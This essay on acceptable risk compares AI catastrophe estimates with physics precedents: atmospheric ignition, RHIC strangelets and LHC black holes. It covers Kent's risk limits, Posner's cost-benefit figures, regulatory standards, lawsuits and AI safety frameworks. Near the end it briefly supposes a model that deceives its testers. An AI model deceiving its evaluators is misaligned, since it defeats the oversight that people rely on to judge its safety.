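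These two conclusions are compatible. If experts' figures mean little, a low P(doom) is no more trustworthy than a high one, and a developer who offers a low one has still not shown that its AI is safe. The biologists who asked for a pause in recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 were in a similar position. Paul Berg recalled in 2015 that members of his committee had privately thought the experiments carried little or no risk, but "nobody could say zero risk". They asked for the pause because they had no data to support their low credences. Hubinger has no such data either, and his credence is above 10%.

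## How small a risk is acceptable, and who may accept it

Even if everyone agreed on the chance of a catastrophe, somebody would still have to decide whether it was low enough to go ahead. The physics cases give less guidance on this than people who cite them tend to assume. Kent (2003), a physicist at Cambridge, complained in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that nobody seemed to have seriously examined how improbable a disaster must be before an experiment may proceed. Compton had reportedly set a limit, but when Kent asked about it in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". The physicists who reviewed RHIC eventually declined to set a limit, but Kent tried to work one out.

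### A bound that still allows 120 deaths

Kent accepted that the true risk from RHIC was probably small or zero. He objected that both 1999 papers had at first presented their bounds on that risk as reassuring by themselves. He proposed judging a bound by imagining that the true risk is exactly that large and asking whether you would still go ahead.

Dar and colleagues' upper bound on the risk was 2 in 100 million over ten years, which meant up to 120 expected deaths among the 6 billion people then alive. Kent thought it clear that no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public, for example through a radiation leak. He guessed that most people would set the limit somewhere below ten deaths. He argued that a 2-in-100-million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths. His argument assumes that a society should not prefer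 a gamble to a certain loss of the same average size, and that the deaths of a million people are at least a million times as bad as one death.

The bound from the survival of the Moon was much weaker. In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues put the bound at about one in 10,000 on their most cautious assumptions, which allows up to 600,000 expected deaths. They wrote that this left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they withdrew the phrase, tightened the bound tenfold and wrote that they would not try to decide what upper limit was acceptable. Kent thought this response was adequate scientifically but not politically. He understood that the American government had approved the collider partly based on the original version, and Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in April 2003.

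In a note added in 2015, he guessed at how such able physicists had gone wrong. If a disaster at RHIC were almost certain, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, which would almost certainly have been destroyed. The Moon's survival is therefore overwhelming evidence against a near-certain disaster. But if the chance of disaster were one in 10,000, cosmic rays would have made only about one such strangelet, on average, in the Moon's whole history, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of escaping. Its survival is therefore very weak evidence against a risk of that size.

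Kent found a related slip in the other paper, where Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. Their bound on the risk of destroying the Earth was 2×10⁻⁹ a year, which adds up to a probability of about one over that time and so rules nothing out. The bound guarantees only that the Earth's destruction early in the run is unlikely.

### One in a million billion

Kent based his own limit on the rules for British nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board required the yearly risk of serious harm to the people most exposed to a waste site to stay below 10⁻⁵, and wanted operators to keep reducing it until it was below 10⁻⁶. An accident at such a site would typically kill fewer than ten people. If the most that society tolerates is a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing about five people, the equivalent limit for killing 6 billion is about 10⁻¹⁵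 a year.

This counts only people now alive. Kent then supposed that 10 billion people at a time, each living for a century, could inhabit the Earth for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁷ lives, ten million times the present population, and lowers the limit to 10⁻²² a year. He admitted that this step was controversial, partly because it is hard to say who suffers the loss when people never exist. But the waste rules required the same protection for future people as for present ones.

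Either limit would be very hard to meet. The chance that a safety argument contains a serious mistake is vastly greater than 10⁻¹⁵, so a careful person could get their overall credence in a disaster that low only if the disaster were absurd on other grounds. Kent warned against giving up too easily, and suggested that more theoretical work and a gradual start to the experiments could have lowered the RHIC bounds a great deal. That is plausible, but the safety arguments could still have contained a mistake. His limits work better as a test for a calculated bound than for anyone's P(doom), so critics who say that AI is 10 trillion times too risky by Kent's standard are misapplying it.

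Some people at CERN and Brookhaven considered a much looser standard, which Kent calls the asteroid test. An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might well wipe out humanity, so perhaps an experiment is acceptable if it adds less than about 10⁻⁹ a year to the risk of extinction. Kent objected that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent could hardly justify this by pointing out that everyone dies eventually. AI developers could not claim to come close to meeting even this test. Hubinger's figure of 10% over a decade is about 1% a year, or 10 million times the test's limit.

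### Posner's price for the Earth

All of these limits ignore what people gain by taking the risk. Richard Posner, an American appeals judge known for applying economics to law, tried to include the gains in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He valued a human life at $50,000, multiplied that by 6 billion people, and doubled the result to allow for future generations, which put the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion. He assumed a one-in-10-million chance of a strangelet disaster each year. The expected loss over RHIC's ten years, after discounting future losses, was about $500 million.

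He set this against benefits of $250 million a year, a number he admitted he had made up. The collider would then be worth $2.1 billion and cost $1.7 billion, for a net benefit of $400 million. Subtracting the $500 million left a loss of $100 million, so perhaps Brookhaven should not have run the experiment.

Small changes in the assumptions reverse the answer. In *The Big One*, a review of Posner's book, Parson (2007) points out that with benefits of $200 million a year the collider would lose money even if it were perfectly safe. With the bound from Dar and colleagues in place of Posner's one in 10 million, the risk costs only $10 million and the collider is worth building. In *The Black Hole Case*, the lawyer Eric Johnson recalculated with $35,000 a life and benefits of $350 million a year, which he considered no less reasonable than Posner's figures, and found a net benefit of $1.1 billion.

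Posner's value of $50,000 per life is oddly low. Economists usually infer a value of several million dollars from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. Posner cut this by a factor of about a hundred for risks below one in a million because, he argued, people tend to ignore such small chances. Parson found none of his reasons persuasive, and *The Black Hole Case* makes the obvious objection that a death is just as great a loss when the accident was unlikely. At the usual values, the risk from RHIC would cost up to $50 billion, more than any plausible benefit from the collider.

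Even at Posner's low price per life, a 10% risk from AI gives an expected loss of $60 trillion. Some people who build AI expect it to be worth more than that, so the answer would again depend on a guess about the benefits. At $5 million a life and with today's population, the expected loss is $4 quadrillion, more than thirty years of current world output. Faster economic growth alone would probably not make up for that, although the much longer lives that Bostrom hopes for might. Posner also doubted that people in rich countries gain much from consuming still more, and thought such gains were unlikely to justify a higher risk of catastrophe. He did not apply any of this to superintelligent machines, which he set aside because he thought they would need decades of further scientific progress.

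### Multiplying small chances by large numbers

Counting expected deaths at least avoids assigning a monetary value to a life. The table uses today's population of about 8 billion, so its expected deaths for Dar and colleagues' bound are higher than Kent's figure of 120.

| Chance of killing everyone | Where the number comes from | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁵ a year | Kent's limit, counting only people now alive | 0.000008 a year |
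| 2 in 100 million | Dar and colleagues' bound for RHIC | 160 |
| Three in a million | Compton's reported limit | 24,000 |
| 2% | Aaronson's Faust parameter | 160 million |
| 10% | Hubinger's figure for AI, at its lowest | 800 million |

Compton's limit of about three in a million looks lax when expressed as expected deaths. In 1945, when about 2.3 billion people were alive, it would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the war was killing on an average day. Someone who believed the bomb would shorten the war could defend that risk if he ignored future generations. A company that wants to sell a better chatbot can't make the same defense. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of GPT-5 killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on".

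Yet he does not call such a risk forbidden, because he is unsure that the multiplication is legitimate. Others are sure it is not. Alvaro De Rújula, who co-wrote the CERN paper on strangelets, told *New Scientist* it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population, a remark Kent reports with some dismay. De Rújula had a point, though it seems not to be the one he intended. The bound was a ceiling on the risk, so 120 was a ceiling on the expected deaths from RHIC, and nobody had shown that the expected number was even as high as one.

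A deeper problem with the method is that, when the stakes are large enough, the answer can depend entirely on differences in probability that nobody can detect. *The Black Hole Case* tries to put a number on Giddings and Mangano's finding that the LHC posed "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The phrase could fairly be read as a probability of zero or of one in a trillion. If the probability is zero, the expected loss is zero however much the Earth is worth, but if it is one in a trillion and the Earth's value is infinite, the expected loss is infinite.

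The problem arises even when the stakes are finite. Häggström notes that Bostrom's largest estimates of how many people could ever live, which include people in other galaxies, would turn even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of extinction into trillions of expected deaths. Taken literally, this reasoning would rule out even everyday acts such as crossing a street. Häggström now thinks arguments about AI need not appeal to future generations, because the people at risk include his readers and everyone they love.

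These objections are much weaker when the estimated chance that everyone dies is 10%. If the true figure is 5%, the expected deaths fall from 800 million to 400 million, a large error that would hardly change anyone's decision. A critic doesn't even need to multiply the probability by the population, because a 10% chance that everyone dies gives each person a 10% chance of dying that way.

### What regulators ask of reactors and aircraft

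One person's risk can also be compared with ordinary safety rules. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites two of them. American aviation rules aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator limits a person's yearly chance of dying in a nuclear accident to one in 10,000, and its inspectors generally stop asking for improvements when that chance is below one in a million.

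The aviation target is much stricter than the limit on all fatalities that Engels and colleagues quote because it covers only one kind of failure. An aircraft that flew nonstop for a year would have less than a one-in-100,000 chance of that failure. American regulators can be stricter still with private companies. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) reports that the agencies responsible for the environment and for food and drugs often step in when a product has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person.

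By these standards Compton's limit of three in a million is fairly ordinary. If the Trinity test had carried that risk, each person on Earth would have faced less danger from it than British rules allow a nuclear plant to impose on its neighbours in a year. The limit seemed shocking because everyone would have died together. Hubinger's figure of about 1% a year is a hundred times the British maximum for any individual, even ignoring that the whole species would die at once. So if something like Hubinger's figure is right, critics of AI companies can make their case from the rules for nuclear plants alone, without relying on Compton or Kent.

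Bostrom's heart patient might accept a far greater risk, but patients decide for themselves. Regulators limit the risk from a nuclear plant because its neighbours do not get to make that choice.

### Thirty-five releases at 2%

AI companies release new models repeatedly, so a risk limit that seems acceptable for one release may not be acceptable for every release. If each release had a 2% chance of ending humanity, the most that Aaronson might accept for AI as a whole, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98^35, or about 49%. Häggström warns that anyone who accepts a 2% risk for GPT-5 will presumably accept it for GPT-6, GPT-7 and every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Six companies that each released three models a year would reach 35 releases in just under two years.

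Keeping the total risk at 2% would mean limiting each of the 35 releases to about 0.06%, or one in 1,700. Some authority would then have to divide the allowance among competing companies and decide what happens when it runs out. Reactor limits avoid part of this difficulty because they apply to each year of operation. The RHIC bounds similarly covered all the collisions in ten years.

The sum assumes that each release carries a new risk. Atmospheric ignition didn't work that way. Whether air can burn is a fact about nitrogen, so once one bomb had failed to ignite it, exploding another of the same size added no risk. Companies release new AI models because they can do more than the old ones, so a harmless release doesn't show that the next will be harmless too, as it might if the models stayed the same. The hydrogen bomb is the closer comparison, and Teller had Breit's group redo the ignition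 analysis before the first test of one.

### Physicists judging their own experiments

In all the physics cases, the people who judged the risk were close to the people who wanted to take it. Wartime secrecy kept the ignition question from everyone outside the project, even though their lives were supposedly at stake.

A decision about accelerator risk in the 1970s was nearly as private. Theorists had suggested that collisions between heavy nuclei might create an abnormally dense kind of matter, and somebody at a conference asked what would happen if it could grow. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* recounts that the laboratory at Berkeley had been running an accelerator, the Bevalac, that might make such matter. In January 1978 seven scientists, including Tsung-Dao Lee, who had helped propose the new matter, met behind closed doors for a day and a half.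 They agreed that the Bevalac would not produce the matter in a dangerous form, partly because cosmic rays had not destroyed the Moon, and saw no need for special precautions. When the physicist Joseph Kapusta asked the laboratory for a copy of their one-page report many years later, the director's office could not find one.

Brookhaven published its review, a great improvement, but its director chose the reviewers. Posner doubted that they were disinterested, because physicists in the field wanted the experiments to happen. Kapusta counters in his history that the four reviewers had rarely or never worked together, and that physicists relish finding mistakes in one another's work. Both are right. Kent found mistakes in the review and the reviewers corrected it, as Kapusta would expect. But Kent was an outsider whom nobody had asked to check the review, and the collider was already running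 by the time the final version of his criticism appeared.

Posner wanted Congress to consider a federal board that could forbid research projects that posed an undue risk to human survival. The Italian physicist Francesco Calogero made a more modest proposal, in which a "red team" of scientists would try to prove the experiment dangerous while a "blue team" assessed it objectively. Either arrangement would have given someone a professional reason to look for dangers.

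Johnson noted that American government agencies may act against a company over a one-in-a-million risk to one person, yet the Department of Energy started RHIC when the upper bound on the risk to the whole planet, from one of its own reviewers' models, was one in 10,000. The comparison is a little unfair, because an upper bound is not an estimate and the reviewers relied mainly on theory. But he is right that the department was judging its own experiment and that no other body had to agree.

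### Suing to stop the end of the world

Several outsiders took their objections to court. Walter Wagner, whose letter to *Scientific American* had started the alarm over RHIC, sued in California in 1999 and in New York in 2000. *Law and the end of the world* (Cartlidge, 2010) reports that the Californian court said it had no authority over a laboratory in New York, and that the New York court dismissed the other suit because the Californian one was still under way.

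The LHC attracted a wider range of opponents. A Swiss court dismissed a case because treaties protect CERN from legal action in its host countries. The European Court of Human Rights refused to halt the collider in a short email that gave no reasons. Wagner and another plaintiff, who described himself as a leading researcher in "Time Theory", sued in Hawaii under an environmental law. The judge ruled that America's share in the project was too small for the law to apply, but she wrote that the debate "is of concern to more than just the physicists" and suggested that the plaintiffs take their disagreement to politicians. *The Black Hole Case* notes that no court ever ruled on whether the collider was safe.

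American judges can stop an activity merely because it is dangerous, though they rarely do. In 1946, the year of the ignition report, an appeals court considered a coal company that was removing the pillars of rock from its mine in a Kentucky mountainside above a railway. A lower court had refused to intervene because a landslide would kill people only by an unlikely coincidence. The appeals court disagreed and wrote that it would not "gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, those words would close the railway as well as the mine, since trains also put lives at risk, but *The Black Hole Case* argues that they could support an order against a collider.

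The judge would then have needed to decide who was right about black holes, possibly within days. Experts could not have helped much, because nearly all of them had a personal stake, fearing either for their careers or for their lives. American courts also ask whether an expert's theory can be tested, and the theory that the LHC would destroy the Earth could be confirmed only by the Earth's destruction. Even a successful start would not have settled the matter, since a black hole might grow unnoticed for years. John Ellis overlooked or ignored this when he told colleagues in August 2008 that the best way to end the argument was to get the LHC working.

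In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson proposes that judges examine the physicists instead of trying to settle the physics. They could ask how new the theory is, how long the chain of reasoning is, who has a stake in the answer and whether the organisation listens to bad news. Investigators of the space shuttle *Columbia* disaster in 2003 blamed NASA's culture as much as the piece of foam that broke the heat shield. Don Lincoln, a physicist on one of the LHC experiments, told Cartlidge that he would hate to see a project's fate "rest on a silver tongue instead of a scientific fact".

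The LHC itself is the best argument against this solution. It was safe, but it would have done badly on several of these questions, because the theory was new and only one member of CERN's final safety panel came from outside the laboratory. A judge can use evidence about people to decide how far to trust a safety argument, but stopping every project with an untrustworthy argument would stop many harmless projects.

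An AI company would be easier to sue than CERN because no treaty protects it. It would also do worse under Johnson's questions. A judge would find no accepted theory, a huge financial stake and a head of alignment science who says the company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Courts tend to give weight to statements people make against their own interest, and nobody at CERN made a comparable admission. But the judge would still have no set limit on acceptable risk to apply.

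### Asking the passengers

Kent wanted society to agree on acceptable risk limits before anyone proposed a particular experiment. He also wanted serious research, well in advance, on whether the experiment could meet those limits, involving experts with no stake in the outcome. At RHIC, reviewers instead worked out a bound when the machine was nearly finished and then called it comfortable. James Gillies of CERN replied to similar criticism by telling Cartlidge that the laboratory's council, which represents its 20 member states, has to endorse everything the laboratory does. That is the closest any of these cases came to democratic consent, although a disaster would also have destroyed countries with no seat on the council.

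Disinterested experts could say how large a risk is and whether it exceeds a limit, but they have no special right to accept it for other people. Häggström considers whether AI companies need everyone's informed consent, as a surgeon needs a patient's, and concludes that the medical requirement does not carry over to AI. Giving each person a veto would prevent anyone from building anything that affected the whole world, but without a veto, some people would bear the risk without having agreed to it, and calling this "informed consent" would be misleading. He asks instead for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, though he sees neither condition met at present.

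Voters can be wrong about science. *The Black Hole Case* reports that when Ellis spoke to his colleagues in 2008, he mentioned a poll in which most people thought the LHC was not worth the risk. If CERN had needed the public's approval, it might never have switched on a harmless machine. Häggström cites polls suggesting that most people in the West would like to slow the race to superintelligence. A sceptic could dismiss these polls in the same way, but with less reason, because many of the people who build AI agree with those who want to slow it down, whereas nearly every physicist who had studied the LHC's risks disagreed with its opponents.

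### Limits in 2026

AI companies have started to set limits in advance, as Kent recommended, but on what a model can do rather than on the chance of catastrophe. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 developers signed safety commitments, and companies have since published frameworks with capability thresholds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds these thresholds largely qualitative. A typical one refers to "meaningful uplift" for someone trying to make a biological weapon, and gives no number that an outsider could enforce.

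*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of 7% for setting a risk tolerance, because its framework never states one. The assessment recommends that the company state the most risk it will accept in each area, ideally as a probability of a given number of deaths or amount of economic damage. Compton reportedly stated his limit for atmospheric ignition as a probability. Stating a limit commits a company to very little if it cannot estimate the risk, but it would at least let the public see whether the company's own staff think it has exceeded the limit.

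A company can hold back a model without setting a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe. For example, it might shelve a model that deceived its testers. But if the company writes the standards, runs the tests and makes the decision itself, and the standards cover only how a model behaves, outsiders still don't learn what chance of catastrophe it would accept.

Outside auditors would be more independent than CERN's final panel was, though less so if the company chose and paid them, much as Brookhaven's director picked his reviewers. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules, but this doesn't show whether the rules allow too much risk. Kent wanted society to answer that question before the experts began work.
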